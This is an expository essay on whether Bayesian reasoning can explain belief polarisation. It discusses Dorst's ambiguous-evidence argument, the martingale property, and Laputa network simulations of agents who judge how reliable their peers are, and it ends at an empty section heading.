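A proof that Bayesian agents can diverge needs only one suitable set of probabilities. To find out whether such sets are rare, Jern and colleagues drew probabilities at random for the three arrangements of claim, evidence and third factor that allow opposite updating. They ran 20,000 trials for each version, each with two simulated people who had different priors. The two diverged in between 4.8% and 11.7% of trials, depending on the arrangement and the method of drawing probabilities. So divergence doesn't need finely tuned numbers, but nobody knows how closely random probabilities resemble people's beliefs in real disputes, or how often those disputes have one of these arrangements.

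Jern and colleagues also tested whether people respond to such a problem as Bayes' rule requires. They showed 417 people online how common four diseases were among earlier patients. The diseases fell into two classes, and participants judged which class a new patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result pointed to the most common disease in the likelier class and the other to the rarest disease in the other class, so a Bayesian would dismiss the second result and become more confident. In another, the results pointed to diseases that should have made a Bayesian less confident. In a control condition, the results indicated only the two classes and should have cancelled out.

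Some participants also had to say which test was more likely to be right. Among these, 43% became more confident in the first condition, compared with 22% in the control condition. In the condition that should have lowered confidence, 63% became less confident, compared with 39% in the control condition. Among participants who didn't have to choose between the tests, the most common response in the first condition was to become less confident, contrary to Bayes' rule. People responded to the structure of the problem, but many didn't update as Bayes' rule requires. The experiment gave participants the probabilities they needed, whereas Lord and colleagues' students had to supply their own.

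Opposite updating may be too rare to need much explanation. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* distinguishes between people who move from a moderate position to a more extreme one and people who start neutral and then take a side. It counts only the first kind of change as polarisation, which did occur when people read mixed evidence, but infrequently.

To show that a particular dispute has a Bayesian explanation, researchers would need to measure people's beliefs about both the main question and the side question, before and after they see the evidence. *Rational Irrationality* takes a step towards this by fitting Bayesian models to experimental data on climate change beliefs to identify which factors contribute to polarisation. A good fit doesn't show that people reasoned this way, because many patterns of updating can look rational if researchers have enough freedom in choosing the background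 beliefs.

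## Whether polarisation that people can predict can be rational

The agents in these theorems can end up far apart after seeing the same evidence, but none of them can predict which way their own opinion will move. People often can predict this about themselves. For example, a student who leaves a conservative town for a liberal university may have a good idea of what he will think about gun control in five years. Standard Bayesian theory implies that a rational person could not expect their opinion to shift in a particular direction, and philosophers disagree about whether the student is irrational or the theory is wrong.

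### The martingale property

A Bayesian agent's present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and philosophers often call it reflection. An agent at 0.50 who is about to see one 60% signal expects to move to 0.60 or 0.40 with equal chance, which average 0.50. An agent at 0.69 has a 0.54 chance of seeing a favourable signal, which would take it to 0.77, and a 0.46 chance of seeing an unfavourable one, which would take it to 0.60. Its belief is more likely to rise than fall, but the possible fall is larger than the possible rise, so the average is still 0.69.

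The general proof has two steps. Multiplying the probability of receiving a piece of evidence by the probability of the claim given that evidence gives the probability that the claim is true and the evidence arrives. Adding up these products for every piece of evidence that might arrive gives the probability of the claim, which is the present belief.

Because of this property, a full Bayesian agent who knows how her friends lean can't expect talking to them to move her belief in that direction. Suppose Ruth is at 0.50 and is about to talk to a friend who has seen three 60% signals but passes on only those that favour the claim. If Ruth knows this and hears one favourable signal, she can infer that the other two were unfavourable, so she falls to 0.40. Her average belief over all the conversations they might have is 0.50. If she is instead a simplified Bayesian agent who takes the friend's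 selection at face value, the same single signal raises her to 0.60, and her average belief after the conversation is 0.64. Talking to friends who lean one way can therefore reliably move a simplified agent in that direction.

In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow applies the same reasoning to people who try to choose their own evidence. Derek Parfit suggested that someone who wants to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replies that such a reader already expects these books to contain impressive arguments. Only arguments that are better or worse than expected should change the reader's mind, just as a juror should keep an open mind after a prosecution case that is no more damning than usual.

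Choosing when to stop gathering evidence doesn't help either. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time, and you toss it until heads outnumber tails. You are sure to get there eventually, but if it takes five or more tosses, the result is evidence that the coin is fair.

An outsider who knows more than the agents can still predict how their beliefs will change. In the earlier example of group shift, a psychologist who saw that all three members' beliefs were above 0.50 could foresee that sharing their evidence would raise those beliefs. Before hearing from the others, no member could have expected their own belief to rise.

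### Shifts that people see coming

Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that people's beliefs regularly break the martingale property. In 1961, for example, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Most Oxford students accepted the distinction between sentences that are true by meaning alone and sentences that are true because of how the world is, and most Harvard students rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, and his choice of university was no evidence either way. But once he had chosen Oxford, he could expect to come to accept the distinction.

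It is harder to show that such shifts are large enough to violate the martingale property. *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, another essay by Dorst, cites a study in which 30.3% of college students became more liberal and 16.8% became more conservative. The average shift would be zero if the conservative shifts were 1.8 times as large as the liberal ones. If all the shifts were 20 points, the average would be less than 3 points. A reader of the essay also objected that liberals may be more likely to choose college. But people who are going to become more liberal wherever they study could foresee that too, so selection wouldn't make their beliefs satisfy the martingale property.

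Dorst's better argument does not depend on predicting which side anyone will join. Suppose Nathan gives probability 0.50 to the claim that abortion is wrong and 0.50 to the claim that guns increase safety, and sees no connection between the two. He therefore gives probability 0.50 to the claims being both true or both false. He also knows that most people who follow politics accept both or reject both. He thinks there is at least a 40% chance that he will become a Republican who is at least 70% sure that both are true, and at least a 40% chance that he will become a Democrat who is at least 70% sure that both are false. His expected future probability that the claims are both true or both false is then at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is above his present 0.50.

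Nathan could restore the balance by deciding now that the two issues are probably linked. Dorst therefore gives a more general argument that works whatever link Nathan starts with. It assumes only that his later opinions on the two issues will tend to go together, and that he doesn't expect to see a weaker link between the issues than he sees now. These assumptions are plausible for many people who are about to take up politics. People who meet them are not full Bayesian agents, but this leaves open whether they are making a mistake.

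### Dorst's argument

Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can be rational. The argument starts from a test of rationality called the value of evidence. An update passes if, beforehand, you would be at least as happy to leave any decision to your later self as to make it now. When this is made precise in a natural way, the test is equivalent to two others. One requires that you expect your later beliefs to be at least as accurate as your present ones. The other requires that nobody can offer you bets, before and after the update, that are certain to lose you money.

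The second idea is ambiguous evidence. Evidence is ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure what it is rational to believe in response. Weak evidence need not be ambiguous. For example, a marble drawn from one of two urns may be only weak evidence of which urn it came from, but you can know exactly how weak.

Dorst proves that if evidence is never ambiguous, an update passes the value test exactly when it obeys the martingale property, meaning that the average later belief equals the present one. If evidence is ambiguous, an update can pass the test without obeying this property. So if an update is rational exactly when it passes the test, a predictable change in belief can be rational if and only if evidence can be ambiguous.

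Dorst's main example is a word puzzle. Haley has a few seconds to decide whether a string of letters and gaps, such as P-A-ET ("planet"), can be completed to make an English word. She gets a solvable puzzle if a fair coin lands heads and an unsolvable one if it lands tails. Suppose that when there is a word, she finds it half the time. The table shows how confident she should be that there is a word, first if she is a standard Bayesian who learns only whether she found one, and then in Dorst's model.

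| What happens | Chance | Standard Bayesian | Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The models differ only in the middle case. Dorst argues that a solvable string often contains subtle hints that it is solvable. Haley should respond to these hints even though she can't be sure she has noticed any, so after a failed search she doesn't know whether the rational belief is 1/3 or 2/3. Her beliefs are more accurate in Dorst's model, with an expected squared error of 0.08, compared with 0.17 for the standard Bayesian and 0.25 if she had never looked. They also drift upwards on average, because finding a word proves that the string is solvable, while failing to find one leaves her unsure what to believe.

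Haley has no false model of her sources, but she can't be certain what her evidence supports, so she is neither a full Bayesian agent nor a simplified one.

### The word-search experiment

Dorst recruited 250 people online, excluded 25 who failed attention checks, and showed each of the rest evidence about four coin tosses. In the word-search condition, "Headsers" got a solvable string when the coin landed heads, and "Tailsers" got one when it landed tails. In the control condition, people saw a marble drawn from an urn. For a Headser, the urn held one black marble and one of another colour after heads, and two non-black marbles after tails. A black marble was therefore conclusive evidence of heads, like finding a word, and any other marble was weak evidence of tails, like failing to find one. But with the marbles, people could work out how to respond in either case.

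| Average confidence in heads afterwards | Headsers | Tailsers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word search | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Urn | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

Everyone began at about 50%, so the word searches drove the two groups apart, much further than the marbles did. The groups diverged because of the predicted asymmetry, in which Headsers' average confidence in heads rose to 67% when their string was solvable but stayed near 50% when it wasn't.

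The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that these shifts are rational. Dorst calculates that the squared error of the average belief fell from 0.25 to 0.17 in both groups. But by the error identity described earlier, the average belief can become more accurate even if individual beliefs do not. Dorst's reported means and standard deviations imply that individuals' average squared error after the word searches was still about 0.25, the same as if they had ignored the strings and stayed at 50%.

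The results also give little sign that people who missed a word still picked up hints that there was one. In Dorst's model, people who find no word should be 33 percentage points more confident that there is one when there is than when there isn't. Among participants who said they had found nothing, the difference was 3 points (42% against 39%), which was not statistically significant. Many people who said they had found a word were not very confident of it, so Dorst also counted everyone below 100% confidence as not having found one. The difference then rose to 8 points and was statistically significant, but Dorst had not registered this analysis in advance.

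A more ordinary mistake, underestimating one's own skill at word puzzles, could produce the same drift. Suppose people find half of the words that exist but think they would find only a quarter. Given that estimate, their belief that a word exists should fall to 0.43 after a failed search, instead of 0.33. Their average belief across all searches then rises to 0.57, very close to what Dorst's model predicts. The urn control can't rule this out, because the experimenter told people what was in the urns, whereas they had to guess how good they were at word puzzles.

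### From small drifts to firm opinions

A drift from 0.50 to 0.58 on one puzzle is modest, but drifts on many separate questions can add up to near certainty on a broader one. Suppose Haley does 100 puzzles, each with its own coin. Her initial probability that more than half of the coins landed heads is 0.46. If the searches turn out as she expects, it will rise to about 0.97. Even if only 45 coins landed heads, it would typically rise to about 0.90. Thomas, who gets solvable strings after tails, becomes just as sure of the opposite.

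Dorst compares the coins to individual facts about gun ownership, such as a school shooting or a case of self-defence. Someone in a liberal city becomes better at recognising evidence that guns are dangerous, and someone in a conservative town becomes better at recognising evidence that they are useful. The two might agree about any single case they discussed, but they can't remember and discuss all the cases that shaped their general opinions. Learning that they disagree does little to bring them together, because both expected it. Aumann's theorem doesn't imply that they will agree, since neither is sure that both have responded rationally to their evidence.

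Dorst acknowledges a drawback of this extension. If Haley is 90% sure that she will end up 90% sure of something, and she trusts her final opinion, she should already be at least 81% sure of it. The whole sequence of searches therefore fails the value test, although she expects each search to make her more accurate.

Dorst deals with this by requiring an update to pass the test only for the questions that the person should care about, in this case how the coins landed and how the searches went. Between puzzles Haley forgets the letters but keeps her opinion. She can then no longer wonder whether she read the hints correctly, so she treats her current opinion as the right one and goes on to the next puzzle. Dorst proves that she can expect each step in such a sequence to make her more accurate about the coins, yet be nearly certain from the beginning that the whole sequence will make her nearly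 certain that most landed heads.

### One-sided arguments in a simulated group

Dorst then uses the model to explain why people who discuss an issue with like-minded friends tend to become more extreme. Suppose you give a claim a probability of 0.50 and are about to hear an argument for it, which you think is equally likely to be good or bad. A good argument would raise the claim's probability to 0.60 and a bad one would lower it to 0.40. Dorst assumes that good arguments are easier to recognise than bad ones. If this one is good, your confidence that it is good rises from 0.50 to 0.90, but if it is bad, your confidence falls only to 0.40. Your probability for the claim then moves to 0.58 or 0.48, which average 0.53.

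In the simulation, one group of agents receives a long series of randomly generated arguments for a claim and the other receives arguments against it. The groups move steadily apart, as each agent could have predicted. If agents check the arguments for flaws and always find a flaw when there is one, nothing is ambiguous and the drift disappears. If they find only some of the flaws, checking can weaken the drift or even reverse it, so that arguments for a claim make agents doubt it.

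The agents in this simulation don't talk to one another or learn what others think. They represent members of a group only in that each hears one side. The drift also follows from the assumption that bad arguments are harder to recognise than good ones. Dorst cites some evidence that people are worse at spotting fallacies than at recognising valid reasoning. For example, the argument that Jack can't have been carrying a gun on a Monday because he carries one at weekends may seem valid at a quick glance, although the conclusion doesn't follow. But someone who knows that bad arguments often sound good could allow for this, as Ruth allowed for her friend's selection. Dorst's theory works only if such people can't fully correct for it.

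In a related simulation, agents choose which of two conflicting studies to examine for flaws, based on which examination they expect to improve their accuracy most. Agents tend to examine studies on the side where they are better at finding flaws, so groups that are better at finding flaws on opposite sides diverge. The expected change in confidence from a single examination is small. In Dorst's worked example, someone who is 25% confident of a claim can expect to be 24.2% confident after looking for flaws in a study that supports it.

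### Whether the evidence is really ambiguous

A defender of the standard theory can accept that Haley notices hints and treat them as ordinary signals. Suppose a string "feels" solvable in two-thirds of the cases where she misses a word and in one-third of the cases where there is none. If she finds nothing, her belief that there is a word should be 0.50 when the string feels solvable and 0.20 when it doesn't. Her average belief is then 0.50 again, so there is no drift. Her squared error is 0.15, so the hints still make her more accurate.

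Dorst answers that this assumes Haley can always tell which feeling she has had. She may know her own belief and still doubt whether it is the belief her evidence supports, just as someone can respond to a hint without being sure there was one. If she later learned that the missing word was "heart", she might reasonably think she should have seen it. But people also say this about words they had no real indication of, so her reaction doesn't settle the matter. The dispute is about whether a rational person can always be certain of something, if only how things seem to her.

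Salow argues that you must always be able to tell from your evidence what that evidence is, because otherwise you could manipulate it. Suppose that looking at a red wall teaches you that it is red, but looking at a white wall under a red light teaches you nothing. You could then ask a friend who knows whether your colleagues like you to paint a white wall red if they do, and to shine a red light on it if they don't. Looking at the wall would give you either conclusive evidence that you are popular or no evidence at all, which Salow finds absurd.

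Haley could do something similar by asking for a solvable puzzle if she is popular and an unsolvable one if she isn't. Dorst's model implies that she can expect the puzzle to raise her confidence that she is popular. This is partly defensible, because she also expects to become more accurate, and her confidence falls if she is unpopular. Still, it is strange that a rational person could raise her average confidence in anything this way.

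*Updating for Externalists* agrees that raising your own confidence at will "is not rational inquiry", but keeps the idea that people can be unsure what their evidence is. It concludes that such people should give up the usual rule of conditioning on what they learn.

### Whether value is the right test

The value test might be too strict. Das's *The Value of Biased Information* describes someone who is 99% sure that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is white under a red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. Suppose that looking and smelling tell the person only what is true, but never reveal that either sense has failed. The person's confidence then rises to 100% if the wall is red sandalwood and to 99.5% in each of the other cases, so it rises whatever happens. Das argues that people who update in this way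 may sometimes do better to refuse free evidence. If these updates are still rational, then an update can be rational without passing the value test.

This standard might also be too weak, at least in the relaxed form that predictable polarisation requires. Dorst conjectures that the polarising sequence would be impossible if each step also had to be valuable for questions about what the rational opinions are. He replies that someone who cares only about how the coins landed can't be faulted for taking steps that each improve their expected accuracy about the coins. But Haley knows at the start where the steps lead, and would refuse the whole series if she could commit to doing so. Dorst calls this a tragedy, in which reasonable steps lead to an unreasonable result. That may describe many people well, but it doesn't show that their final opinions are reasonable.

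This worry can also be put in terms of bets. Suppose Haley sells someone, for her own price of 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads, and buys it back at her new price after the puzzle. If her prices follow Dorst's model, she loses 8 cents a round on average. She gains 17 cents whenever there is no word, but over hundreds of rounds she is almost certain to lose money. This doesn't contradict Dorst's theorem, which concerns bets whose terms don't depend on her opinions.

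### Drift without ambiguity

Predictable drift can also arise more simply, when agents don't allow for how they got their evidence. The essay *Ideological Bayesians* describes a professor whose comments are aggressive half the time and, independently, insightful half the time. His critics notice whenever he is aggressive, and when he isn't, they consider only whether he is insightful. They therefore become certain that each aggressive comment was aggressive, but still give each of the others a 0.50 probability of being aggressive. After 100 comments, the average critic in the essay thinks that about 75 were aggressive. His fans, who look for insight in the same way, estimate that about 50 were aggressive and 75 insightful.

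Both groups apply Bayes' rule, and everything they learn is true. But they are simplified Bayesian agents, because they ignore what they could infer from what they do and don't notice. A critic who knew he had this habit would infer that a comment that hadn't struck him as aggressive wasn't aggressive, and would reach the correct figure of 50. The drift also appears when the habit is imperfect, for example when critics check for aggression in 90% of aggressive comments and 50% of the others. The drift doesn't depend on an unusual view of evidence or rationality, and people could predict it in others, or even in themselves, even if they couldn't remember which comments they had failed to notice.

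## Simulations of agents who must judge how reliable their peers are

Most of the agents in the theorems know how often their sources are right, or at least start with a settled view about it. In everyday life, people often have to form that view as they go. Where the truth comes out later, they can check what a source said against it, as the makers of a pregnancy test do when they compare its results with what happened to the women who took it. Jurors can't do this, because they hear a witness once, about an event that nobody can rerun. But they can still consider how plausible the testimony is, and trust a witness a little less for saying something unlikely. Hahn and colleagues call this expectation-based updating. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people do something like it in simple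 experiments.

Several researchers have used Laputa, a program that Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson developed at Lund University, to simulate networks of agents who judge one another in this way. Its agents are simplified Bayesians because they treat all reports as independent, even when the sources have been talking to each other.

### How a report changes belief and trust

Olsson (2013) sets out the model in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*. In each round, an agent may receive a signal from the world and may hear from its neighbours in the network. Each agent has a threshold for speaking. If the threshold is 0.75, for example, the agent may tell its neighbours that the claim is true once its degree of belief reaches 0.75, or that the claim is false once it falls to 0.25. Between those values the agent stays silent. It never shares its degree of belief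 or its reasons.

A source's reliability, r, is the probability that what it says is right. The listener doesn't know r, so it has a probability distribution over every value from 0 to 1, and the average of this distribution, t, is its trust in the source. A source with an r of 0.5 is guessing. A source with an r near 0 is nearly always wrong, so a listener who knew this could learn the truth by believing the opposite of what it says.

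Suppose the listener's belief is b and a source says that the claim is true. Then:

new belief = bt / (bt + (1 − b)(1 − t))

In other words, the listener multiplies its odds by t/(1 − t). If the source says that the claim is false, the listener divides by the same number. The report also changes the weight that the listener gives to each possible value of r:

new weight on r = old weight on r × (br + (1 − b)(1 − r)) / (bt + (1 − b)(1 − t))

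The numerator is the listener's probability that a source of reliability r would call the claim true. The denominator is the average of that probability over all values of r. For a report that the claim is false, b and 1 − b change places.

A listener trusts a source more when the source's report fits what the listener already believes, and less when the report is surprising. The listener's belief moves towards the report if its trust in the source is above 0.5, and away from the report if its trust is below 0.5.

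### Repeated denials from one source

Suppose Ruth gives a claim a probability of 0.90 and meets a new source. Her weights on r follow a Beta(2,1) distribution, which rises steadily from zero at r = 0 to a peak at r = 1, so her trust is 0.67. The source then repeatedly denies the claim. The table compares Ruth, who updates as Laputa's agents do, with a full Bayesian agent who starts with the same belief and the same weights on r.

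| Denials heard | Ruth's belief | Ruth's trust | Full Bayesian's belief | Full Bayesian's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The first denial halves Ruth's odds, but it also surprises her, so she trusts the source less. The second denial therefore has a smaller effect. After two denials her trust is below one half. She now thinks the source is wrong more often than right, so she takes the third denial as evidence for the claim. After five denials she is more confident than when she started.

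Tom has the same doubts about the source, but his belief starts at 0.10. He expected the first denial, so his trust rises to 0.74 while his belief falls to 0.05. From the third denial on, he and Ruth move in opposite directions in response to the same words.

The full Bayesian agent becomes less confident in the claim with each denial, because it tracks the connection between its doubts about the source and its doubts about the claim. If the claim is false, the source has been right every time and is probably very reliable. With this distribution, n denials are n + 1 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so the odds on the claim fall from 9 to 9/2, then 9/3, then 9/4. Ruth stores her belief and her trust separately and loses this connection, much like Loh and Phelan's simplified agents. She lowers her trust because she believes the claim, then uses the lower trust to strengthen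 her belief. Lord and colleagues objected to the same reasoning in their students.

The order of the reports also affects Ruth, although it shouldn't. One denial and one confirmation from the same source cancel out for the full Bayesian agent, who stays at 0.90. Ruth ends at 0.84 if the denial comes first and at 0.87 if the confirmation does. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) make the general point in *Formal models of source reliability* that updating belief and trust one report at a time gives too much or too little weight to evidence, depending on whether it fits what the agent expects. A Laputa agent is therefore a naive Bayesian, not an optimal one.

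Laputa's agents judge their own observations in the same way. Olsson points out that, oddly, an agent whose observations are always right may come to distrust them if it starts out thinking the claim unlikely. If we reverse true and false in Ruth's figures, an agent who starts with a credence of 0.10 in a true claim and correctly observes five times that it is true ends at 0.08.

### Groups that shift and groups that divide

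Olsson first simulated debates in which all agents could hear one another and none received signals from the world. In 1,000 groups, the agents began with beliefs just above 0.50 and with trust in one another. After ten rounds, nearly all of them were almost certain that the claim was true. This group shift happens quickly because, if a listener's trust is 0.75, each report triples the odds, so three reports raise a belief from 0.50 to 0.96. Agreement also raises trust, which makes the next report count for more.

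Olsson then made some agents distrust one another and made others say the opposite of what they believed. Groups still shifted together when their members were honest and trusted one another, or lied and distrusted one another. Groups tended to divide when members trusted liars or distrusted honest peers.

Honest people who start out agreeing can end up with opposite beliefs. In a small example, Ruth and Tom both start with a belief of 0.65 in a claim and speak once their belief passes 0.58. Each trusts the other only to degree 0.38, and so treats what the other says as evidence for the opposite. Ruth happens to speak first and says twice that the claim is true. If Tom's trust stays the same, his belief falls to 0.53 and then to 0.41, and he starts saying that the claim is false. His denial raises Ruth's belief to 0.75. In Olsson's run with similar numbers, one agent became certain that the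 claim was true and the other became certain that it was false.

Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, looked at how widely this happens. They simulated groups of 50 agents who received signals from the world and talked to one another. They tried five patterns of starting belief, from undecided to sharply divided, and three balances between agents' trust in themselves and in others, then varied trust more finely. Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, counts 285 kinds of group in total. All of them diverged to some degree, and most reached the maximum, with one camp certain that the claim was true and the other certain that it was false. Undecided groups split about evenly. Groups that leaned towards the truth still split, with the larger camp on the true side.

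The accuracy of members' signals in these groups followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so about a quarter of members received signals that were wrong more often than right. Even full Bayesian agents might take a long time to work out whose signals were misleading, but they would not usually become certain of opposite answers within 30 rounds, as members of most of these groups did.

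### Disagreement about the cause

Pallavicini and colleagues tested several explanations for the divergence by changing parts of the model. Without trust updating, the groups still diverged, but more slowly. They also diverged when agents could speak again only after receiving a new signal, and when the network had fewer links. Pallavicini and colleagues concluded that Laputa's agents don't respond to higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good one's own reasoning is. If someone just as careful as you disagrees with you, you should trust both that person and yourself a little less, but Laputa's agents reduce only their trust in the other person.

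Olsson replies that this can't be the cause, because groups polarise even when nobody observes anything for themselves, and an agent's trust in its own observations then makes no difference. This answers the specific proposal well, but it doesn't rule out a broader version in which disagreement makes an agent less sure of the belief itself. Full Bayesian agents already respond to disagreement this way, because a peer's contrary opinion is evidence that the peer has seen something they haven't.

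Olsson's own explanation is that agents judge reports by how well they fit their expectations and allow for the possibility that a source is systematically wrong. In one example, a source repeatedly tells Mary and John that a claim is true. Mary starts with a credence of 0.75 in the claim and a trust of 0.54 in the source, and John starts with 0.25 and 0.46. After one report, Mary's credence rises to 0.78 and John's falls to 0.22. After 20 rounds, Mary is almost certain that the claim is true and John is almost certain that it is false. Full Bayesian agents with these starting points would also move apart, since they disagree about whether the source is more often right or wrong.

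Olsson also gives a version in which Mary's and John's trust are each distributed symmetrically around exactly 0.50. The first report doesn't change their beliefs, but it raises Mary's trust and lowers John's, and from the second report on their beliefs diverge. A full Bayesian agent would never change its belief in the claim here, because a long run of reports that the claim is true is just as likely from a reliable source if the claim is true as from a systematically wrong source if it is false. The divergence therefore comes entirely from Laputa's way of updating.

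Olsson also argues that polarisation can be rational because it can accompany progress towards the truth. He measures progress by the group's average belief in the true claim. If John starts at 0.10 and Mary at 0.75, the average rises from 0.425 to 0.50 as they move to opposite extremes. In a typical larger simulation, the average rose by 0.119 while the standard deviation of beliefs, which can't exceed 0.5, rose by 0.257.

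This measure rewards unjustified certainty. An agent whose belief is 0.60 expects to score 0.52 by keeping it and 0.60 by jumping to 1 for no reason. John and Mary's average individual squared error rises from 0.44 to 0.50, because John is now certain of something false. The simulations show that a group's average belief can improve while its members divide, but not that the members have reasoned well.

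### Networks with and without communication

Hahn and colleagues (2024) designed their simulations to separate the effect of communication from the effect of updating trust. Each agent in a network had a "shadow" that started with the same belief and trust and received the same signals from the world, but never heard from other agents. Any difference between an agent and its shadow must therefore come from communication. Hahn and colleagues also compared agents who updated their trust, starting from Ruth's Beta(2,1) distribution, with agents whose trust in every source stayed at 0.66.

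The networks had 30, 60 or 90 agents, connected mostly to those nearby but with a few long-distance links. Every agent started with a belief of 0.50. In each of 50 rounds, an agent had a 10% chance of receiving a signal, and an agent more than 80% confident either way had a 25% chance of speaking. The signals were right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time. Hahn and colleagues averaged the results over 100 runs for each combination of settings.

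Better signals made beliefs more accurate in every condition, and agents who updated their trust were about as accurate as agents who didn't. Communication helped when signals were good and could do harm when they were poor. A rough calculation with the simulation's settings shows why. An agent with fixed trust speaks only when it has at least three more signals on one side than on the other, since a surplus of two raises its confidence only to 0.79. The table shows how often such an agent is right when its own signals first lead it to speak, and what happens if its listeners then become certain that it is right. For comparison, it gives the average error of an isolated agent with five signals, the average number agents received.

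| Accuracy of signals | Chance that the first speaker is right | Squared error if listeners become certain | Squared error of an isolated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 66% | 88% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 96% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The simulated errors differ from these because many agents speak in the simulations and some networks stay divided, but the pattern is the same. Communication spreads the opinions of whichever agents become confident first, and with 55% signals those agents are often wrong. An agent who ignored everything and stayed at 0.50 would have an error of 0.25, which is lower than either figure in the first row.

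Hahn and colleagues also had agents receive signals more often and talk less often. With a 50% chance of receiving a signal and a 20% chance of speaking, communication helped at every network size and every level of signal accuracy. When they swapped the two probabilities, the benefit became unreliable for signals that were 55% accurate.

Hahn and colleagues measured polarisation with the strict test described earlier (one agent above 0.999 and another below 0.001). They found none among the shadows with fixed trust but some among those who updated their trust, because trust in a consistent source grows. Seven favourable signals in a row take an updating agent from 0.50 to beyond 0.999, while an agent with fixed trust needs eleven to get that far. A full Bayesian agent with the same doubts about the source would be at only 0.89 after seven.

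Communication produced polarisation even among agents with fixed trust. This counts against Olsson's explanation, since these agents never judge a source by what it says and never suspect anyone of being systematically wrong. They also can't update in opposite directions on the same report, because they all respond to it identically. Updating trust and communicating together often produced more polarisation than the sum of their separate effects, and this grew with the size of the network.

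Hahn and colleagues take this as a warning about social media, whose owners want ever larger networks. They argue that size alone doesn't produce the effect, because polarisation didn't increase with size among the shadows with fixed trust. This comparison is weak because such a shadow needs a surplus of eleven signals to count as extreme but gets only about five in all, so these shadows wouldn't polarise in a network of any size. A test that requires one extremist at each end is also easier to meet in a larger network. If each member had an independent 2% chance of becoming certain of the wrong answer, the chance of at least one such member would be 45% in a network of 30 and 84% in a network of 90.

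Hahn and colleagues also recorded the widest gap between adjacent beliefs in each network, and this grew with network size too. It is better evidence for an effect of size than the first measure, because adding agents who didn't talk would tend to fill gaps. The gap may have grown because each agent kept the same number of direct contacts as the network grew, so a larger network contained more separate neighbourhoods that could settle on their own opinions.

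The pattern of links mattered less. Hahn and colleagues varied it from a regular grid, in which an agent's contacts mostly know one another, to a random network, in which they mostly don't. Accuracy hardly changed, and as the clusters broke up, polarisation fell somewhat among agents with fixed trust but not among agents who updated their trust. An agent with fixed trust can hold on to a minority opinion only if like-minded neighbours keep repeating it, whereas an updating agent can do so alone by distrusting everyone else.

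An earlier study, *Truth tracking performance of social networks* (Hahn, Hansen and Olsson, 2020), found that network structure matters much more for accuracy. It used Laputa to test many kinds of network whose members began undecided and could consult outside sources. The average number of contacts and the amount of clustering together accounted for 96% of the differences in how well the groups found the truth. More of either made groups worse at finding it and made it more likely that all or part of the network would lock into a false opinion.

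The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the 2024 simulations kept the number of contacts fixed and because 96% is a share of the differences between networks, which may themselves be small. Angere and Olsson (2016) found in *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!* that dense networks did worse in Laputa, but could do better if their members sent less.

### Counting dependent reports as independent

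All of these results depend on agents treating every report as fresh evidence. Suppose a neighbour with fixed trust has seen only three signals, all favourable, and so has a belief of 0.88. The first time the neighbour says the claim is true, an undecided listener moves to 0.66. By the third time, the listener has reached 0.88, which is what the neighbour's evidence warrants if the signals are right 66% of the time. Further repetitions are double counting, and by the eleventh the listener is above 0.999, although the neighbour may have learned nothing new. The listener will also have started speaking by then, and the neighbour counts its own opinion as new evidence when the listener repeats it.

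Olsson admits that repetition is a problem if the messages are opinions, and suggests treating each one as a new argument instead. The listener would then be right to move every time, and people do seem to shift their views only when they hear arguments they haven't already considered. But Laputa keeps no record of the arguments an agent has, so an agent who has never observed anything can keep producing new ones for as long as the simulation lasts. In Olsson's closed debates, this unlimited supply produces the whole shift from just above 0.50 to near certainty, whereas a real group would run out of new arguments.

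Letting agents speak only after a new signal removes only the simplest kind of double counting. Pallavicini and colleagues made this change, which seemed to rule out double counting, and Olsson reports that a similar change made no significant difference. But suppose an agent's belief in a claim is 0.95 and it receives a 60% reliable signal against the claim. Its belief falls to 0.93, so it still says that the claim is true, and its listeners become more confident in the claim even though the new signal was evidence against it. Agents also still hear opinions from their neighbours that were partly shaped by what they themselves said earlier.

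Olsson defends the independence assumption as a useful simplification, since people often do assume that their sources are independent, and says that nobody has given a reason to think it distorts results in any particular direction. But its direct effect in a conversation among trusting agents is to make beliefs too extreme, as the eleven repetitions show. Hahn and colleagues attribute the polarising effect of communication to double counting.

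When a full Bayesian agent with a correct prior is more than 99.9% sure of something, it is wrong less than one time in a thousand. In a network of 90 such agents, the chance that any of them is that sure of a wrong answer is therefore below 9%, however much they talk. A polarised network contains agents that sure of opposite answers, at least one of whom must be wrong, so the chance of polarisation is also below 9%. Any higher rate must come from simplifications in how agents count reports or judge the quality of their evidence.

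### Whether plausibility is a reasonable guide to reliability

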